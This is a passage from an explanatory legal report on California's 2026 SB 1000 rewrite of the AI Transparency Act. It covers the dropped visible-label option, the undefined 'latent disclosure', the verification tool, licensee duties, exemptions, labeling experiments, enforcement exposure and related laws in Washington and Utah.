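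Indicator notes that some of the 13 companies committed to watermarking only after the Californian and EU laws had taken effect. Meta and Google did not answer Piedmont Exedra's questions about whether they were complying. Both had signed the provider section of the EU code, as had Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The other seven companies in the test were Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and the developer of Grok. None of them was among that section's 103 signatories on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Signing is voluntary, so their absence is not evidence of a breach.

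Companies that were late in California faced little financial risk. If a missing tool counts as one violation a day, a company without one from 2 August to 29 September would owe $295,000. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the Act does not let private individuals sue, so only government lawyers can seek that money. In 2025 the state's Department of Justice told legislators that to enforce AB 853 it would need two more deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary, and that its existing budget could not cover them.

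## The September 2026 rewrite: the visible label dropped, the hidden record kept

By the spring of 2026, Senator Becker wanted to abolish the visible label before anyone had to offer it. His bill, SB 1000, passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1, and in a June analysis the California Legislature expected it to change the Act before the duties began on 2 August. The bill was not yet law on that date, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a copy of the provision checked on 7 September, still has the old wording. The governor signed SB 1000 on 30 September, and it took effect immediately, with no transition period for the small companies it brought under the Act.

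The governor's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the bill as helping Californians identify AI-generated material but does not mention that providers no longer have to offer a visible label.

### Old text and new

The new wording comes from the text of SB 1000 that CalMatters publishes.

| | Until 30 September 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
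| Providers covered | Those whose publicly accessible system had over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Those with any generative system publicly accessible in California |
| Manifest disclosure | Providers had to offer it | No duty |
| Content that needs a latent disclosure | Images, video and audio that the system "created" | Images, video and audio that it "created or altered, except by minor modification" |
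| What the record conveys | Provider's name; system's name and version number; time and date; unique identifier | The same, but with "version information" instead of a number, plus whether the system "created or altered" the content |
| Limits on the duty | "Technically feasible and reasonable" for the four items; "technically feasible" for durability | "Technically feasible" for the whole duty |
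| Durability | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with |
| Industry standards | "Consistent with" widely accepted ones | "Compliant or interoperable with" widely recognised ones |

Without the user threshold, the Act deliberately covers a hobbyist who adapts an open model and puts it on a public website. According to the California Legislature's May analysis, the duties should also fall on people who download and modify open-source systems. Covering these smaller services was sensible, since Rijsbosch and colleagues had found that most services built on existing models did not mark their output. Becker's argument that adding provenance data costs little compared with developing a model holds for a company that trains its own, but a hobbyist may have spent almost nothing on development and faces the same $5,000-a-day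 penalty as Google.

It is less clear whether a website that only passes prompts to another company's model "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system. TechNet also asked for an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, because a provider cannot control what its business customers generate. The final text does not include one, although a system that only business customers can use may not count as "publicly accessible".

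The new text makes clear that a provider must include a latent disclosure when a user has its AI system remove a bystander from a real photograph, because removing a person is not on the list of minor modifications. The list covers changes to brightness, contrast or colour; sharpening; saturating; resizing; scaling; cropping; converting the file format; and "denoising and removal of background noise in audio". It doesn't limit how much these edits may change what a picture seems to show. For example, a tool that colours a black-and-white photograph changes only its colour, and one that enlarges a blurred face may invent features while "scaling" it. According to the California Legislature's April analysis, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, asked for more precise descriptions. The only later change to the list was the removal of "resampling".

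The added item, "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content", could mean that a provider must record which of the two happened, or only that AI was involved. The wording in an earlier draft, whether AI had "generated or modified" the content, is closer to a yes-or-no question. A provider can satisfy both readings by recording "created" or "altered", and C2PA manifests already make that distinction.

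Under the revised feasibility limit, providers can no longer leave out an item because including it would be unreasonable, for example because of the cost. But they can now argue that it was not technically feasible to make a disclosure that their checking tool could read or that followed industry standards. The 2024 text had no such exception for either requirement. *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, overlooks these changes and lists the feasibility limit under what "remains unchanged".

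Under the 2024 text, a provider might have met its own duty with a private watermark that no platform had to read. Becker gave this mismatch as a reason for the bill, and the stricter wording on standards makes relying on a private watermark alone much harder to defend.

### "Latent disclosure" without a definition

SB 1000 deleted the definitions of both "latent" and "manifest". Losing the definition of "manifest" makes little difference, because no duty uses the word any more. But providers must still include a "latent disclosure", and the Act no longer explains what that is. The June analysis lists the deletion without giving a reason.

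A court would probably give "latent" its ordinary meaning of present but hidden, which is close to the old definition. SB 1000's findings support this reading because they contrast "manifest and latent provenance information". A provider could reply that the Legislature must have deleted the definition for a purpose, and that a disclosure no longer has to be hard for people to perceive.

Suppose a provider prints a small QR code in the corner of every picture, linking to a permanent page with all the required information. Under the old definition, this disclosure was manifest because anyone could see the code. Now the provider could argue that it is latent because nobody can read the information without a phone. The provider might be right about the meaning of "latent" and still fail the durability requirement, because anyone can crop out the code. Whether a disclosure qualifies now depends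 more on the requirements for durability, standards and the checking tool than on the word "latent".

Even after the deletion, providers must include the disclosure "in" the content, so a fingerprint or other record kept only in a database is still not enough. Providers can also continue to offer visible labels or add them by choice, because SB 1000 did not ban them.

The sections that AB 853 added in 2025 do not refer to any provision that has disappeared, but they no longer fit the rest of the Act perfectly:

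- The platform section, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces as AB 2713 rewrote it, uses neither "latent" nor "manifest". Its main terms, such as "provenance data" and "digital signature", still have definitions.
- The California Legislature's 2025 text bars download sites from knowingly offering a system that "does not place disclosures pursuant to Section 22757.3". That section still exists, but the only disclosure it now requires is the latent one. The rule applies to a "GenAI system hosting platform", whereas the Act defines a "GenAI hosting platform", a mismatch that SB 1000 left in place.
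- Camera makers must offer a "latent disclosure" from 2028, so the missing definition affects them too. Their record must contain a "version number", although AI providers now need only "version information".

### The renamed checking tool

The rewrite renames the 2024 text's "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool" and no longer requires providers to build their own. They can direct users to a third party's tool if it meets the Act's requirements, works with their latent disclosures, and is clearly accessible from within the generator. The Act does not require providers to share a tool, but if many chose the same one, someone who came across the picture of the flooded street would not have to guess which company's checker to try.

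Providers can now also limit access to the detection tool to prevent malicious misuse. An attacker might, for instance, keep editing a picture and resubmitting it until the tool no longer finds the watermark.

The old tool could never show personal provenance data, but the new one can show personal information if the person concerned has expressly agreed to include it in the content. This may suit an artist who wants credit. The provider must first warn that the information becomes part of the file's "permanent digital footprint" and that nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

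SB 1000 also deleted the definition of personal provenance data, which had made it unclear whether the tool could show the unique identifier that the record must contain. Some doubt remains because the Act uses the definition of personal information in California's consumer privacy law, which covers identifiers that someone could reasonably link to a person.

Providers may not collect, use, keep, sell or share personal information from the tool's users or from submitted content beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". TechNet complained that this stops providers from using the operational data they need to maintain and improve their tools. But the separate limit on keeping submitted files is gone, so a provider may be able to keep a picture that contains no personal information.

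Another sentence, which could cause more trouble, bars a provider from making access to the generator itself depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Read literally, this stops the provider of an image generator from requiring an email address or a name on a payment card, because the Act requires neither. The March draft had allowed providers to collect data for "user authentication". The final wording does not provide a narrower meaning, but a court may well find one, since nothing in the committee analyses suggests that legislators meant to ban ordinary accounts.

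### Licensees, games and assistive technology

Under SB 1000, providers no longer have to revoke the licence of someone who disables the latent disclosure and can send a notice instead. When a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission to use the system or send the notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to tell the provider which it has done. If the licensee does neither or fails to reply, the provider must report the licensee to the attorney general.

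If a provider discovers the problem on a Monday morning and uses all of its 72 hours, the notice goes out on Thursday and the licensee has until the following Monday. A week can therefore pass before a report is required, and the Act sets no deadline for the report. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees, so a provider that does not check on them may never have to act.

The choice also creates a gap, because a licensee must fix the system or stop using it only if it "receives a notice". The old text required licensees to stop after a revocation, but the new text has no equivalent for licensees whose permission the provider simply ends. The provider could still sue them for breach of the licence, and a licensee that has rewritten the system may be a covered provider itself. Licensees that ignore a notice now face the ordinary $5,000 penalty, but the sentence that applies the penalty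 for each day of a violation does not list them.

SB 1000 narrowed the entertainment exemption to "exclusively non-user-generated videogames", removing television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences". The change came after the June analysis, which reported that the exemption would stay as it was. The change probably matters little to a studio that uses AI privately to make a film, because the Act covers only publicly accessible systems, but it matters more to a streaming service that lets viewers interact with an AI-generated character.

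Assistive technology received a temporary exemption. The advocacy group Disability Rights California had told legislators that people with conditions such as ALS and cerebral palsy use AI voices instead of natural speech. Marking that speech as AI-generated could misrepresent a person's own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. Becker had feared that bad actors would exploit an outright exemption, so his June draft instead required the record to state whether a system was "designed to primarily function as assistive technology".

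The final text exempts assistive systems from the Act until 1 January 2029, and a provider that falsely claims the exemption owes $50,000 per violation, counted daily. After that, the systems must mark their output, and the hidden record must identify them as assistive. This addresses the concern about misrepresenting someone's words but worsens the concern about privacy, because anyone who checks a recording could learn that the speaker may be disabled.

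The $50,000 penalty also expires on 1 January 2029, but the ban on false claims continues. Because SB 1000 excludes breaches of that ban from the ordinary penalty, a false claim in an advertisement would then carry no penalty under the Act. A false entry in the hidden record could still cost $5,000 a day as a breach of the latent disclosure duty.

### The argument over visible labels

Becker's main objection to visible labels was that people may assume unlabeled content is authentic and labeled content is suspect, whether or not that is justified. The 2024 option was especially prone to this problem because users could decline the label. Someone planning a fraud would decline it, even if someone making a joke might accept it, so the most deceptive pictures would be among the unlabeled ones.

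His bill's findings also state that a visible label may contradict the hidden record, damaging trust in the content's stated origin and in the authenticity of the people and institutions it shows. Anyone can type "AI-generated" across a genuine photograph, and the Senate committee reported concerns that visible labels were easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, wrote that offenders had reportedly labelled real images of child sexual abuse as AI-generated, hoping that investigators would turn to other cases first. Dropping the visible-label option will not prevent this, since offenders can add the words themselves, but it may avoid giving fake labels the authority of a familiar official one.

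Software can easily put a caption on a picture or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. Making these labels hard to remove is difficult, but the Act required that only as far as it was technically feasible. TechNet called manifest labelling "unfeasible", which is hard to accept as a description of the 2024 duty.

CITED defended the option as the most accessible way for consumers to learn quickly where content came from. It accepted that labels could mislead but thought their usefulness outweighed the risk "in the vast majority of use cases". It still offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The June analysis lists no opponents.

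Experiments support Becker's concern, though not necessarily his solution. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand asked 1,568 people online which news headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. People who saw "false" stamped on some of the false headlines were willing to share 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines.

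The labels therefore lowered sharing by 13.7 percentage points where they appeared and raised it by 6.4 points where they did not. If those effects stayed constant, labels would reduce total sharing of false headlines only when about a third or more of those headlines were labeled. This is a rough guide, because people would probably read less into a missing label if labels were rare. But it shows why a label may do little good if deceivers can leave it off.

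A third group in the same experiment also saw "true" stamped on some of the accurate headlines. This group was willing to share 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, fewer than people who saw no labels, so marking some real content had removed the false reassurance.

Altay and Gilardi tested the other half of Becker's claim in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label, so people do not treat the two labels as equivalent.

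Both experiments used headlines, and Pennycook and colleagues' labels were about truth, not origin, so people might react differently to a label on a realistic video. The results are still relevant to California because visible signals are coming back. From January 2027, large platforms must tell users when a surviving record identifies content as AI-generated. Pictures that have lost their records will appear alongside that content without a notice, so the risk Becker described will remain. The camera records due from 2028 are closer to the remedy that worked in the experiment, since they will let platforms mark genuine recordings too.

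### Fifty-nine days of liability

The requirement to offer a manifest disclosure option was in force for 59 full days, from 2 August to 29 September. At one violation a day, a covered provider that never offered the option faced $295,000 in potential penalties. If it also had no detection tool and a court counted the two failures separately, the total would be $590,000.

SB 1000 largely removes this risk for a missing label option. It provides that a suit filed before the bill took effect "shall not be maintained" if the conduct would no longer violate the Act. For example, a city attorney's suit filed on 15 September over a missing label option would have to end. A suit over a missing latent disclosure could continue, because the Act still requires that disclosure.

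The clause does not mention suits filed after 30 September over conduct in August or September, but a provider sued now over the missing label would probably win. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court held that when the Legislature repeals the statute on which a claim wholly depends, without preserving existing cases, those cases end. A government lawyer could argue that the Legislature ended only the earlier suits and so left later ones possible. That reading would be hard to reconcile with *Mann*, and it would punish a company because officials had been slow to sue.

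As of early December 2026, there is no sign that anyone has sued to enforce the Act or challenged it in court. The Legislature expected more cases once small providers were covered. In its May analysis, it put the staff cost of a day in court at about $10,500 but could not estimate how many suits would follow. The state's Department of Justice expected no significant cost to itself.

The federal government could still intervene. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the task force does not appear to have acted against California's act. As Katz noted in August, the United States has no general federal law on content provenance that might replace it.

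### Washington and Utah

Other states had begun to copy the Act before California changed it. Washington passed a similar law, HB 1170, which CITED told the Senate committee in April mirrored California's requirements, including manifest disclosures. If so, a company that removes its label option in California may still have to offer one to users in Washington. Katz describes Utah's provenance law as aligned with the Act but does not say whether it includes a visible label. He was writing seven weeks before SB 1000, when alignment with California could still mean having both kinds of disclosure.
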